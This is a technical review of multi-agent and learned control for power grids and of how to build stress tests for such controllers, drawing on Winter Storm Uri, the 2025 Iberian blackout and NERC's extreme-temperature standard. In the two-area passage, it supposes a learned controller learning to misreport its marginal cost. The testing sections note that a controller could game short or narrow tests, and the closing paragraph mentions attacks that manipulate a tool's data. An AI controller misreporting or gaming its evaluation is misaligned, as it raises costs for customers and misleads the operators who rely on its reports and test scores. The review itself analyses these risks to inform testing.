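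Central control is the simplest design to reason about, and it has a large advantage for N-1 security because checking the loss of a line requires a model of the grid on both sides of it. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) object that the centre is a single point of failure and that operators may be unable to pool sensitive or costly data. They argue for controllers that learn and act locally. Their position paper uses traffic lights as its running example, so its claim that such systems degrade gracefully still needs testing on a grid.

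Distributed optimisation keeps most data local. The two-area problem is a case of optimal exchange:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\sum_i f_i(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_i=0$$

where $x_i$ is the net export of area $i$ and $f_i$ its cost. *Decomposable Formulation of Transmission Constraints for Decentralized Power Systems Optimization* (2020) solves it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). In each round, every area minimises its own cost at the current price, plus a penalty for moving far from the last round's compromise. The price then changes in proportion to the remaining imbalance. The penalty damps the overshoot that a large step size causes in the simple price search.

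ADMM's convergence proof requires convex costs, which roughly means that marginal cost never falls as output rises, but AC power flow equations are not convex. According to *Distributed Power Flow and Distributed Optimization* (2020), ADMM often works well on power systems anyway, but it has no general guarantee of converging. A learned controller that responds to the prices could cause the same problem, because ordinary training does not ensure that a neural network offers more power at a higher price.

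### Other controllers as a source of shift

Each controller experiences the others as part of the grid. Let $P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_{-1})$ be the probability of the next state when controller 1 takes action $a_1$ and all the others take the actions $a_{-1}$. If the others follow the joint policy $\pi_{-1}$, controller 1 faces

$$P_1(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_{-1}}\pi_{-1}(a_{-1}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_{-1})$$

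The physical grid determines $P$, but $P_1$ is an average over the partners' actions. Retraining any partner changes that average, and therefore the dynamics controller 1 observes.

The two lines in the corridor from earlier carry 120 MW together but are secure only up to 100 MW. A controller at each end can redispatch 20 MW. While controller 1 trains, controller 2 acts in 90% of such cases, so controller 1 learns to do nothing. Engineers then retrain controller 2 to save money, and it acts in only 20% of cases. Controller 1 still does nothing, so the corridor is now insecure in 80% of cases, up from 10%.

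*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that a controller's expected return can change when its partners update their policies, even if its own policy and the environment stay fixed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that methods for a single learner are sufficient once the partners have stopped learning.

Retraining both controllers at once can be worse. If each trains on records in which the other nearly always acted, both may learn to do nothing. The next records then contain many insecure hours, so both learn to act, and together they redispatch twice as much as the corridor needs. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) describes such oscillating policies. It also notes that stored experience becomes outdated because it reflects the partners' old policies. Convergence proofs for single learners no longer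 apply, although *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that learners that ignore changes in the others' policies sometimes do well enough in practice.

The price negotiation has the same weakness. If area A installs a large battery fleet whose controller adds 80 MW to A's offer for each extra dollar, the two areas' combined response rises from 20 to 100 MW per dollar. With the old step size of 0.025, each round then multiplies the shortage by $-1.5$, so a procedure that had converged reliably for years starts to alternate between shortage and surplus, with the imbalance growing each round.

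*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several remedies, including a shared evaluator during training, models of the partners' behaviour, and more careful reuse of stored data. On a grid, a simpler precaution is to retrain one controller at a time and leave the others unchanged. The builder then has to test the whole group again, because earlier results for the unchanged controllers depended on how the retrained one used to behave.

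### Shared rewards and conflicting goals

Controllers with a common goal can share one reward, but this makes it hard to determine what each controller's action contributed, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the shared reward on the corridor is $-10$ if the flow remains insecure, and $-1$ for each redispatch. If both controllers act, the reward is $-2$. This is much better than the $-10$ for doing nothing, so training could reinforce both actions, although one redispatch was unnecessary.

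A counterfactual comparison separates the two controllers' contributions. Controller 1's contribution is the actual reward minus the reward that would have followed if it had done nothing and controller 2 had acted the same way. When both act, the reward without controller 1 would have been $-1$, so controller 1 made the result worse by 1. When controller 1 acts alone, the reward without it would have been $-10$, so it improved the result by 9. A central trainer can make this comparison because it has every controller's actions. Ding and Pournaras point out that separate learners have to infer their contribution from local observations, and may reinforce actions that help locally but harm the whole system. In their traffic example, an intersection clears its own queue by sending too many cars to the next one.

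Basing each controller's reward on its own area's costs makes credit easier to assign but can set the areas against each other. In the two-area example, B buys 50 MW from A at 45 dollars, and each area saves 125 dollars an hour compared with acting alone. But if each area charges its customers its marginal cost, A's price rises from 40 to 45 dollars, and A's customers pay 1,000 dollars an hour more while B's pay 1,000 less.

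A can also gain by misreporting. If it overstates its marginal cost by 2 dollars, the price settles at 46, with 240 MW from A and 160 MW from B. A's net cost falls by another 35 dollars an hour, B's rises by 45, and the total cost rises by 10. A learned controller whose reward contains only A's costs could learn to do this by trial and error, even if nobody intended it.

### RAND's simulation of spreading AI

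Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied how a grid's overall performance changes as more of its operators adopt AI. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapts a game that Wang and colleagues published in 2020.

Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, who buy power on behalf of many consumers, choose how much load to serve. Their payoffs are

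$$u_i^{\text{gen}}=-(\alpha_iP_i^2+\beta_iP_i)-\kappa|M|,\qquad u_i^{\text{agg}}=U_i(P_i)-\kappa|M|$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ set a generator's costs, $U_i$ is an aggregator's benefit from serving load, and $M$ is the mismatch between supply and demand after losses. Every operator pays the same large penalty $\kappa|M|$. The measure of social welfare adds up all benefits, subtracts all production costs and subtracts the penalty once. Whenever one operator improves its own payoff and the others stay put, welfare rises by the same amount. The game therefore has no built-in conflict of the kind that led area A to misreport.

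The algorithm, partial spatial adaptive play, repeats these steps:

1. Disconnect some operators from the communication network at random.
2. Pick one operator at random. If it is disconnected, it repeats its last action.
3. Otherwise, it chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp[T\,u_i(a,a_{-i})]$, where $a_{-i}$ are the others' latest actions.
4. All the other operators repeat their last actions.

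A high value of $T$ makes an operator almost certain to choose the best action, and a low value makes the choice more random. Tapia and colleagues represented AI as four separate advantages. An AI-enabled operator could consider every possible action instead of only those close to its current one, could update more often, was half as likely to lose its connection, or had a higher $T$. The researchers tested the wider range of actions with one, three, six, ten and twelve adopters of each type, and also with six adopters among only the generators or only the aggregators. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

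Only the wider range of options and information led to worse collective outcomes as adoption grew. With the other three advantages, welfare rose to a stable level. The table gives the reported welfare values, where higher is better.

| Outcome | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Best level found | About 0 |
| One adopter of each type, full range of actions | About −15,000 on average at the end |
| A few adopters of each type, full range of actions | About −16,000 on average at the end |
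| AI-enabled operators restricted to nearby actions | About −970,000 |
| Poor but stable level | About −4,500,000 |

With one adopter of each type, welfare rose slowly. With a few more, it rose faster and stayed fairly stable, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this case had three or six of each type. At higher adoption, welfare rose even faster, but more runs later fell towards the poor level. In the replication of the original game, where every operator could choose from all actions, no run that reached the poor level recovered.

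Tapia and colleagues attribute the falls to rare bad choices. An operator that can choose any action can occasionally make a very large mistake, which the next operator may be unable to compensate for. Operators restricted to nearby actions make smaller mistakes, so they act as a buffer. But restricting the AI-enabled operators as well left welfare at −970,000, far below the level with a few unrestricted adopters. An intermediate range of actions might do better.

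The explanation is plausible, but the random choice rule may account for much of the effect. Suppose every inferior action has a thousandth of the best action's weight. An operator with ten inferior actions then picks an inferior one in 1% of its updates, and an operator with a thousand does so in half of its updates. Distant actions usually have lower weights than this, so the effect in the simulation would be smaller. Raising $T$ and widening the range together would help show whether the wide range is harmful by itself or only when combined with random choices.

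The "AI" in this simulation also learns nothing. It evaluates its options exactly and then chooses with the same formula as everyone else, so the result is not evidence about trained policies. Tapia and colleagues caution that they studied one algorithm in one implementation and could not fully replicate the 2020 results. The model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and the working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. For builders, the paper is useful as a warning that a trial with one or two advanced controllers may miss a problem that appears only when most operators have them.

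### Stability controllers trained together

Joint training lets controllers learn from data for the whole grid and then act on local data. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the seconds after a short circuit, when generators can swing against one another and lose synchronism. In the study, each of the ten generators on the IEEE 39-bus system has a battery and a controller that charges or discharges it.

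Each controller receives five numbers: its generator's frequency and angle deviations, its own previous command, and the frequency deviations of the two generators most strongly coupled to its own. The controllers first learn to imitate a classical local controller. Reinforcement learning then improves all ten policies using a shared reward and a central evaluator that receives all 50 inputs. Every 100 training episodes, the algorithm averages the ten neural networks into one (the "federated" step), copies it to every generator and lets each copy adapt for 20 episodes. Once trained, the controllers run without the evaluator or the averaging.

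To assign credit, the algorithm gives a stronger training signal to generators with larger frequency and angle deviations. This is a rough substitute for a counterfactual comparison, because a generator close to the fault can be badly disturbed whatever its controller does.

Al-Refai and colleagues tested eight faults, five of which had appeared in training. They tested each fault with three different delays before protection disconnected the faulty line.

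| Controller | Trials stabilised | Mean time, training faults | Mean time, unseen faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical local | 0 of 24 | – | – |
| Classical central | 24 of 24 | 44.6 s | 41.0 s |
| Learned, with two neighbours' frequencies | 24 of 24 | 13.4 s | 9.5 s |

The learned controllers also used 7 to 14 times less control power than the central one. This is a strong result against these two baselines. In earlier work from the same laboratory, networks that imitated a central controller had low prediction errors but failed to stabilise the grid when all the generators acted locally. Rewarding stability directly seems to have worked better than training networks to imitate a good controller.

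However, the unseen faults were only a mild shift from the training faults. They were of the same type and on the same grid, with delays inside the training range, and the central controller also handled them slightly faster than the training faults. The central controller used fixed linear gains, so a more capable central design might have done much better.

The claim that no coordinator is needed also calls for caution. For every fault, the algorithm reselects each generator's two neighbours, using the network as it stands after the line trips. On a real grid, something would have to identify the lost line, recalculate the coupling and redirect the measurements while the generators are swinging.

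Future work still needs to test the effects of communication delay, packet loss and corrupted measurements, and what each component contributes. The calculation takes only 0.056 milliseconds per controller, but measurements may arrive less often than the simulation's 10-millisecond steps. A measurement unit that reports 60 times a second sends a value about every 17 milliseconds and may take up to 33 milliseconds to deliver it.

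Message loss is easy to test in simulation. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) cut all messages between four simulated robots for 50%, 75% or 95% of the time steps, without warning them. The robots still reached their goals reliably at 75%, but performance dropped at 95%. Grid controllers may behave quite differently. For the stability controllers, the tester would also have to choose a replacement for each missing frequency deviation. Zero would mean the neighbour is running at exactly its nominal frequency, which is probably false just after a fault, and repeating the last value would miss its latest swing. Long outages need their own test, since a storm that damages lines can also disable the communication equipment beside them for hours.

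### A manager and twenty line controllers

*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently, giving each of the 20 lines in a 14-substation Grid2Op network its own controller, which can change only that line's connections. When the grid is in danger, a learned manager chooses which controller acts. A graph neural network shared by all the controllers adds information about neighbouring lines to each one's local data. Before reinforcement learning, the controllers and the manager train on demonstrations from an expert program that simulates many options.

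The table gives average survival in five-minute steps, out of a maximum of 8,064 (28 days), on ten validation scenarios and ten test scenarios.

| Version | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 998 | 647 |
| Complete system | 5,452 | 6,114 |
| Without expert demonstrations | 1,985 | 1,878 |
| Without the graph network | 1,206 | 785 |
| Without extra reward shaping | 5,667 | 5,324 |

The complete system survived about 21 days on the test scenarios, compared with just over two for doing nothing. Without information about neighbouring lines, it barely beat doing nothing, so a line's own measurements were far from enough in this design. Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to help with credit assignment, lowered the validation score but raised the test score, and twenty scenarios are too few to tell whether it helps.

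Doing nothing is a weak baseline. Marchesini and colleagues' version of PPO, which stays idle when the grid is healthy, survived 99% of a month on a network of the same size, though under different conditions. Fabrizio and colleagues compared their system with the expert program only on speed (0.19 seconds per decision versus 2.56) and did not report how long the expert program survived.

This system would also stop working without its central manager. The manager needs the flow and limit of every line and the grid's topology, which Fabrizio and colleagues acknowledge restricts how far the design can scale. Only one controller acts at a time, so the experiment also avoids the simultaneous actions that caused problems on the two-line corridor.

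### Local rules with proven stability

Controllers that perform well in training may still cause growing voltage swings like those of the three inverters. In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021), reinforcement learning without a stability constraint sometimes produced unstable controllers. The constrained version was stable by design and had an average cost about 18% lower than the best linear controller's.

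Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extend such guarantees to inverters that exchange some, all or none of their voltage readings. Inverter $i$ changes its reactive power $q_i$ in small steps:

$$q_i(t+1)=q_i(t)+\epsilon\big(\phi_i(\mathbf v(t))-q_i(t)\big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a learned function of the voltages available to inverter $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The proof has two conditions. For any two voltage patterns $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf v'$, the functions must satisfy

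$$\sum_i\big(\phi_i(\mathbf v)-\phi_i(\mathbf v')\big)(v_i-v_i')\le 0,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon<\min\Big\{1,\frac{2}{1+L^2\lVert X\rVert^2}\Big\}$$

The condition on the sum requires the inverters, as a group, to reduce reactive power as voltage rises. $L$ measures how steeply their functions can change, and $\lVert X\rVert$ measures how strongly reactive power affects the voltages. When both conditions hold, the voltages settle at a single equilibrium from any starting point.

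A feeder with one inverter shows why small steps help. If the response is linear and $L\lVert X\rVert=3$, a full step ($\epsilon=1$) overshoots the equilibrium and ends three times as far away on the other side. The proof allows any $\epsilon$ below 0.2, and with $\epsilon=0.15$ each step cuts the distance to 40% of what it was.

Earlier proofs required every inverter to satisfy the voltage condition separately. Yuan and colleagues require only that the inverters satisfy it in total, so one can violate it if others compensate. Communication gives the inverters more freedom to compensate for one another. The control functions are built from gradients of convex neural networks, which satisfy the condition for any values of the trained weights. A poor training set can therefore make the control inefficient but can't invalidate this part of the proof. Communication improved performance in simulations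 of the University of California, San Diego's microgrid, with 13 controllable solar plants.

Yuan and colleagues treat lost messages and noisy readings as errors, and prove that the voltages stay within a distance of equilibrium that grows with the size of the errors. This guarantee is more useful than a high success rate in a few trials because it covers errors that nobody simulated. But the proof relies on linear power flow equations and assumes that active power stays constant while the voltages settle. For the full nonlinear equations, it guarantees a return to equilibrium only if the voltages start close enough, and the researchers do not determine how close that is.

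A change of topology can also lower the proven limit on the step size. If switching moves the single inverter to a longer feeder and doubles $\lVert X\rVert$, the limit falls from 0.2 to about 0.05. The old setting of 0.15 would still work in this simple case, but the proof would no longer cover it. An operator who reconfigures feeders often would need to choose $\epsilon$ for the worst permitted topology and accept slower control on the others.

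Stability also doesn't guarantee that the voltage stays within limits. Yuan and colleagues do not impose voltage limits as hard constraints, because the inverters may lack enough reactive power to meet them. On a sunny afternoon, all 13 solar plants could reach their maximum reactive power, and the voltage could still settle at 7% above nominal.

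## Choosing rare grid events and building the tests

On a 400 kV transmission grid, a voltage 7% above nominal is 428 kV, which is above the 420 kV limit in most of Europe. Relays disconnect power plants when the voltage gets too high. On April 28, 2025, a chain of such disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls this the first event of its kind. A simulator without relays cannot reproduce this failure.

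### From a limit to a test suite

Take a learned controller that switches shunt reactors on a 400 kV grid. These are large coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. The builder of the test suite works in this order:

1. State the limit that must hold, and for how long the grid may exceed it. Here every bus has to stay between 380 and 420 kV, and no plant may disconnect because of high voltage.
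2. List the hazards by working backwards from a broken limit. The voltage could get too high because lines carry little power, because a plant that was absorbing reactive power trips, because a reactor's switch sticks, or because a meter reads low.
3. Choose initial conditions and disturbances separately, then combine them. Losing a solar plant may be harmless with most reactors in reserve and dangerous with none left.
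4. Decide what the controller can observe and do. It should receive only the measurements a real control room would have, with their delays and gaps, and its commands should take as long as the real switches take.
5. Set the pass criteria before the first run, including how to count cases where the solver fails to converge and which existing method the controller has to beat.
6. Have people outside the development team choose some of the scenarios, and keep these from the developers until the final test.

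If half the generation disappears, customers will lose power whatever the controller does, so "no demand lost" would be a useless criterion for such scenarios. The tester can instead run a slow optimisation with full information to find the smallest possible loss of demand, then require the controller's loss to be within, say, 10% of that minimum.

Testers should hide whole types of event from developers rather than a random sample of scenarios. If a tester generates 100 variations of one storm and hides 20 of them at random, the developers have in effect already seen the storm. Reusing the hidden scenarios also weakens the test. A controller that survives 90% of scenarios has only a 0.5% chance of passing all of 50 independent hidden scenarios, but if the developers submit 20 such versions, each with an independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is about 10%.

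The amount of testing should depend on the possible harm. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) sorts uses of AI by consequence, from customer energy reports at the low end to autonomous protection at the high end. A reactor controller belongs closer to the high end because one wrong switch can affect plants across a region.

### Sources of scenarios

| Source | What it provides | What it misses |
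|---|---|---|
| Past events | Real sequences, including interactions nobody expected | Equipment and loads added since; events the grid happened to avoid; causes that nobody recorded |
| Planning standards | Agreed cases that different companies can compare | Combinations outside the standard's categories; behaviour during live operation |
| Multiple simultaneous outages | Systematic coverage of the network's weak points | Common causes and the order of events, unless the tester adds them |
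| Weather models | Heat, cold and wind that affect a whole region together | How equipment fails in that weather; failures on ordinary days |
| Generated data | Large numbers of varied operating points | Dependable rare cases, since the generator has few to learn from |

The number of outage combinations soon grows too large to test them all. A grid with 1,000 elements has 499,500 pairs of outages and about 166 million triples. At 10 milliseconds per power flow, the pairs take 83 minutes and the triples 19 days for a single operating point. A tester therefore has to select combinations, either by a shared cause such as a storm track or with an automated search for failures.

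The number of gas plants that stop at −15°C depends on their insulation, fuel supply and maintenance, so a weather model needs a second model to convert simulated weather into failures. Generated operating points also need checking, because a generative program can combine solar output from a sunny noon with evening demand and produce a case where each value looks plausible but the power flow equations have no solution.

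Past events are known to be possible, but their records may be incomplete. pv magazine reports that missing fault records in the Iberian investigation prevented the experts from determining why some plants disconnected. A tester who recreates the event therefore has to run several versions with different assumptions about those plants.

### Texas, February 2021

Winter Storm Uri brought days of deep cold to Texas and its neighbours. According to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*, the storm left 61,305 MW of generation unavailable, and operators cut off 23,418 MW of demand in the largest controlled power cut in US history. The official inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), published in November 2021, attributed 44% of the generator outages, output reductions and failed starts to freezing equipment and another 31% to fuel problems, mostly with natural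 gas. The cold also froze gas wells, and the power cuts then stopped some gas facilities that needed electricity, which reduced the fuel supply further.

A test with independent outages would almost never produce this. Suppose a grid has 100 equal generators, each out of service 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that 40 or more are out together is about 3 in $10^{15}$. Suppose instead that a severe freeze raises each generator's outage probability to 40% on 1% of days, and that the probability is 9.7% on other days. Each generator's average outage rate is still 10%, but 40 or more are out together on about one day in 190. In a million simulated days, the model with freezes would produce thousands of such days, while the independent model would probably produce none.

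A test limited to thermal overloads would also miss the emergency, because many lines carry less power than usual once operators cut demand to match the remaining generation. A controller could leave millions of people without heating and still receive a perfect score for line flows. The test has to measure unserved demand and frequency as well.

Simulating frequency also requires a short time step. The inquiry found that frequency in Texas stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, and that more generators could have disconnected to prevent damage if it had stayed there for nine. A simulator that recalculates the grid every five minutes might miss most of this period.

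The length of the test also matters. A 1,000 MW battery that stores 4,000 MWh can cover a 1,000 MW shortage for four hours, after which it needs surplus power to recharge. In a storm lasting several days, there may be no surplus. A controller that used up the stored energy and fuel on the first evening would look good in a 24-hour test that began with full batteries and fuel tanks.

A scenario based on Texas should therefore use the same cold weather to raise heating demand and cut generation, both in Texas and in neighbouring regions, so that imports shrink. It should carry fuel and battery charge over from one day to the next and connect gas facilities to the feeders that supply them, so that disconnecting one of those feeders reduces generation further. Some commands should also fail, because a frozen plant does not start when a controller orders it to.

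The failure rates of 2021 may now be too high. During the Arctic storms of January 2025, unplanned outages in the Eastern and Texas Interconnections peaked at 71,022 MW, but operators did not have to cut off demand, according to Power Magazine. T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026) reports that FERC and NERC credited the grid's good performance in the storms of early 2026 partly to better preparation and new cold-weather standards. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, still called Winter Storm Fern, which struck in January and February 2026, a near miss, noting that it was warmer than first forecast and that closed schools and businesses had reduced demand. Fern could therefore be the basis for a good test that keeps today's equipment, restores the missing demand and makes the cold deeper and longer.

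### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

Choosing test days by extreme weather would have missed April 28, 2025, the day of the Iberian blackout. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes a mild and mostly sunny spring day, with voltages within limits and about 70% of Spain's generation coming from wind and sun. Only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage support, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. EPRI notes that the number of units scheduled for voltage control was the lowest recorded in 2025. The dangerous initial condition was therefore a shortage of voltage control, which doesn't appear in data on temperature or peak demand.

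To see why the voltage rose, consider how a line affects reactive power. Its capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, and its inductance consumes it in proportion to the square of the current. If the line carries active power $P$ at voltage $V$, its net production is approximately

$$Q_{\text{line}}\approx BV^2-\frac{XP^2}{V^2}$$

where $B$ is its susceptance (the measure of its capacitive effect) and $X$ its reactance. Take a 400 kV line with $B$ = 375 microsiemens and $X$ = 30 ohms. It always produces 60 Mvar at that voltage. When it carries 800 MW it consumes 120 Mvar, so on balance it absorbs 60 Mvar and pulls the voltage down. At 400 MW it consumes only 30 Mvar, so it now adds 30 Mvar to the grid and pushes the voltage up.

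Suppose the drop from 800 to 400 MW happens because a 400 MW solar plant trips. Solar and wind plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output regardless of voltage. If the ratio is 0.2, the plant was absorbing 80 Mvar. Its trip removes that absorption and also changes the line's balance by 90 Mvar, leaving the region with a surplus of 170 Mvar. The surplus raises the voltage, which can trip the next plant. The line's thermal loading has halved, so a test that scores only thermal overloads would record an improvement.

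The table combines the timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened | What a test needs in order to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Operators damped two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which raised the voltage | Inverter and generator controls, and the effect of each remedy on voltage |
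| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; small solar systems disconnected | Reactive power that follows output; rooftop solar with its own voltage protection |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW | The relay's actual threshold and delay |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 MW disconnected in several provinces | Trips that depend on the voltage after earlier trips |
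| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | Generator angles and frequency, second by second |

In the real cascade, each of these trips raised the voltage and made the next more likely. Simulating random, independent outages would miss this, so the test needs a rule that links voltage to disconnection. It also has to allow for a very small safety margin. Spain's rules let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times, but required some plants to stay connected only up to that same voltage. According to Power Magazine, some relays were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some tripped without any delay.

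The oscillations can be used to test whether a controller solves one problem by creating another. The operators' remedies damped the oscillations, and a controller rewarded only for damping would have scored well at 12:25. A tester should continue the run for at least ten more minutes and measure voltage throughout.

Starting the same scenario at several times would also be useful. At noon a controller could still bring another plant into service or keep more reactors in reserve. By 12:32 operators had about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity connected, and there was no time to connect the rest, which required manual switching. A controller that started then would have had 57 seconds before the first large trip.

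The choice of generator model depends partly on how conventional plants behaved, which is disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says that its reactors and capacitors worked correctly but could not replace the dynamic control that certain generators were required to provide. ENTSO-E's panel also found that some generators fell short, but it adds that the rules did not specify dynamic behaviour and that generators faced no economic consequence for falling short. It also lists Spain's manually operated reactors and wide voltage range as causes. On either account, a simulator in which every generator follows the grid code would have included voltage support that the real grid lacked.

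Red Eléctrica and the panel agree that low inertia did not cause the blackout. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid, but a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the cascade, because it was designed mainly for shortages of generation. Shedding demand also unloads lines, which can raise the voltage further. A tester who rewards fast load shedding in every emergency would train or select controllers for the wrong response to an event like this one.

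### NERC's standard for extreme heat and cold

In June 2023, FERC ordered a planning standard for extreme heat and cold, and in February 2025 it approved NERC's version, TPL-008-1. The standard took effect on April 1, 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026), but only its first requirement, that planners divide up responsibilities, applies so far. The requirements on choosing events and building cases start in April 2028, and those on running the studies and fixing the problems they reveal start in April 2030 (Kang, *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, 2025). ERCOT plans to finish its first study by December 2029.

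NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* sets out the following procedure, which planners must complete at least every five years:

1. Choose one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event for each zone, using at least 40 years of temperature data. Each must be among the 20 most extreme by the three-day average of daily maximum or minimum temperature.
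2. Build a planning case for each event, with demand, generation, transmission and transfers between areas adjusted for the temperature. Build a second, "sensitivity" case for each that changes at least one of generation, demand or transfers.
3. Study each case with no outage, with the loss of a single element, and with the loss of two neighbouring circuits on the same towers or of both poles of a direct-current line. The planner selects the outages likely to have the most severe effects.
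4. Run both steady-state and transient stability studies.
5. Write a plan to correct any failure in the main cases with no outage or a single one. For the other failures that could lead to instability or cascading, planners only have to evaluate and document possible actions.

The weather events and the coordination across large zones are the most useful parts for a tester. A cold spell that covers a whole zone is the right starting point for a Texas scenario. Kang says the cases should include simultaneous generation and transmission outages. But planners forecast those outages themselves, and a case with too few frozen gas plants will make the grid look safe. The sensitivity case may not correct this, because a planner can satisfy the rule by raising demand without changing generation.

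The three-day average helps select long cold spells, but the standard does not require planners to simulate three days in sequence, so they could miss a battery running out on the second night. The 40 years of data also describe the past climate. When FERC (2025) approved the standard, it said it expects projections of future weather to be added to NERC's library of events.

The standard doesn't cover a mild spring day like April 28. NERC's older planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, covers a wider range of conditions, including an off-peak case, more kinds of multiple outage, and extreme events such as the loss of a gas pipeline. A builder would need scenarios from both standards. Both are for planning future grids, so passing them gives no evidence of how a learned controller makes decisions during an emergency.

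A note in TPL-008-1 that would have been critical in Spain requires planners to simulate the removal of every element that protection is "expected" to disconnect. If planners expect relays to follow the rules, their simulations will keep plants connected that would really trip. NERC's ride-through standard for wind, solar and battery plants, PRC-029-1, had a compliance deadline of October 1, 2026. According to ReliabilityFirst's September letter, plants operating before April 2025 must comply in their design by that date, but have to meet the operating requirements only as monitoring equipment becomes available. A tester would therefore be unwise to replace every relay setting with the new standard's values yet.

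### Choosing a simulator

| Model | What it calculates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state AC power flow | Voltages and flows once the grid has settled | Oscillations, the order of trips, and whether the grid ever settles |
| Dynamic model | Generator speeds, angles and average voltages over fractions of a second to minutes | Detailed waveforms and the fastest inverter controls |
| Electromagnetic transient model | Voltage and current waveforms in steps of microseconds | Usually the wider grid and long durations, because of the computing time |
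| Hardware in the loop | How a real relay, inverter or controller responds to a simulated grid | Every device that is still simulated |

Dynamic models vary greatly in what they include. In *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) look for lines and transformers that become overloaded in the seconds after a fault elsewhere, which a static N-1 check can miss. Their model tracks the angles of the grid's buses on the IEEE 118-bus system, with a brief random disturbance near the fault. Adding this randomness makes the model predict that more lines are at risk, but Almada and colleagues caution that it does not make the model more accurate. To keep the calculation fast, they hold every voltage magnitude constant and leave out protection. These simplifications may be reasonable for a first screen, which is how they present the model, but they make it unable to reproduce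 the Iberian cascade.

A simulator can hide a controller's failure. Suppose the reactor controller responds slowly, so that after a disturbance the voltage peaks at 432 kV for two seconds before another reactor brings it back to 415 kV. The tester's pass criterion is "voltage below 420 kV after the controller has acted, and no plants disconnected".

| Simulator | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DC power flow | Voltage stays at its nominal value by assumption | Pass |
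| AC power flow every five minutes | The next calculation gives 415 kV | Pass |
| Dynamic model, all relays set to 435 kV | The peak stays 3 kV below the threshold | Pass |
| Dynamic model, one relay set to 430 kV with no delay | A plant trips, the voltage passes 435 kV and more plants follow | Fail |

The controller is the same in all four rows, but only the last simulator contains both the short peak and the badly set relay. A waveform model with every relay set at 435 kV would also pass the controller, so more computing power doesn't compensate for a wrong setting. The tester should collect actual settings where possible and vary the unknown ones, sometimes in groups, because plants from one manufacturer may share a default.

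Testers also often leave out human behaviour. If the simulated operator connects a reactor the moment the controller's recommendation appears, the test omits the delay that mattered in Spain. The tester can take response times from control-room records and also run cases in which the operator is busy with an earlier alarm, rejects the recommendation or never responds. For a controller that acts by itself, the test should include an operator who makes a manual change at the same moment.

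Before using a simulator for a stress test, the builder should reproduce a recorded disturbance with the existing controls in place. If the simulated voltages don't resemble the measured ones, the controller's score means little. A good match is only partial evidence that the simulator is accurate, because two models with different relay settings can agree on a small disturbance and diverge once the voltage reaches the lower threshold.

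Hardware-in-the-loop testing catches problems that software models tend to omit, such as a delayed message, a wrong sign or a relay whose firmware does not match its manual. A team at Sandia National Laboratories has taken an AI voltage controller from simulation to laboratory tests with real grid hardware and then to two field sites in Lubbock, Texas, according to Sandia Lab News. This order is sensible, but field demonstrations mostly run under ordinary conditions, so engineers still have to test rare events in simulation and the laboratory.

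### Idaho National Laboratory's TAIGR programme

Developers and utilities have no common procedure for such tests. Idaho National Laboratory is trying to create one through Testing for AI Grid Resilience, or TAIGR. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes a voluntary programme modelled on CyTRICS, under which the US Department of Energy tests industrial control systems for security weaknesses. TAIGR is meant to cover AI tools that predict outages or suggest actions to operators. The main risks it addresses are plausible but wrong recommendations and attacks that manipulate a tool's data or model.

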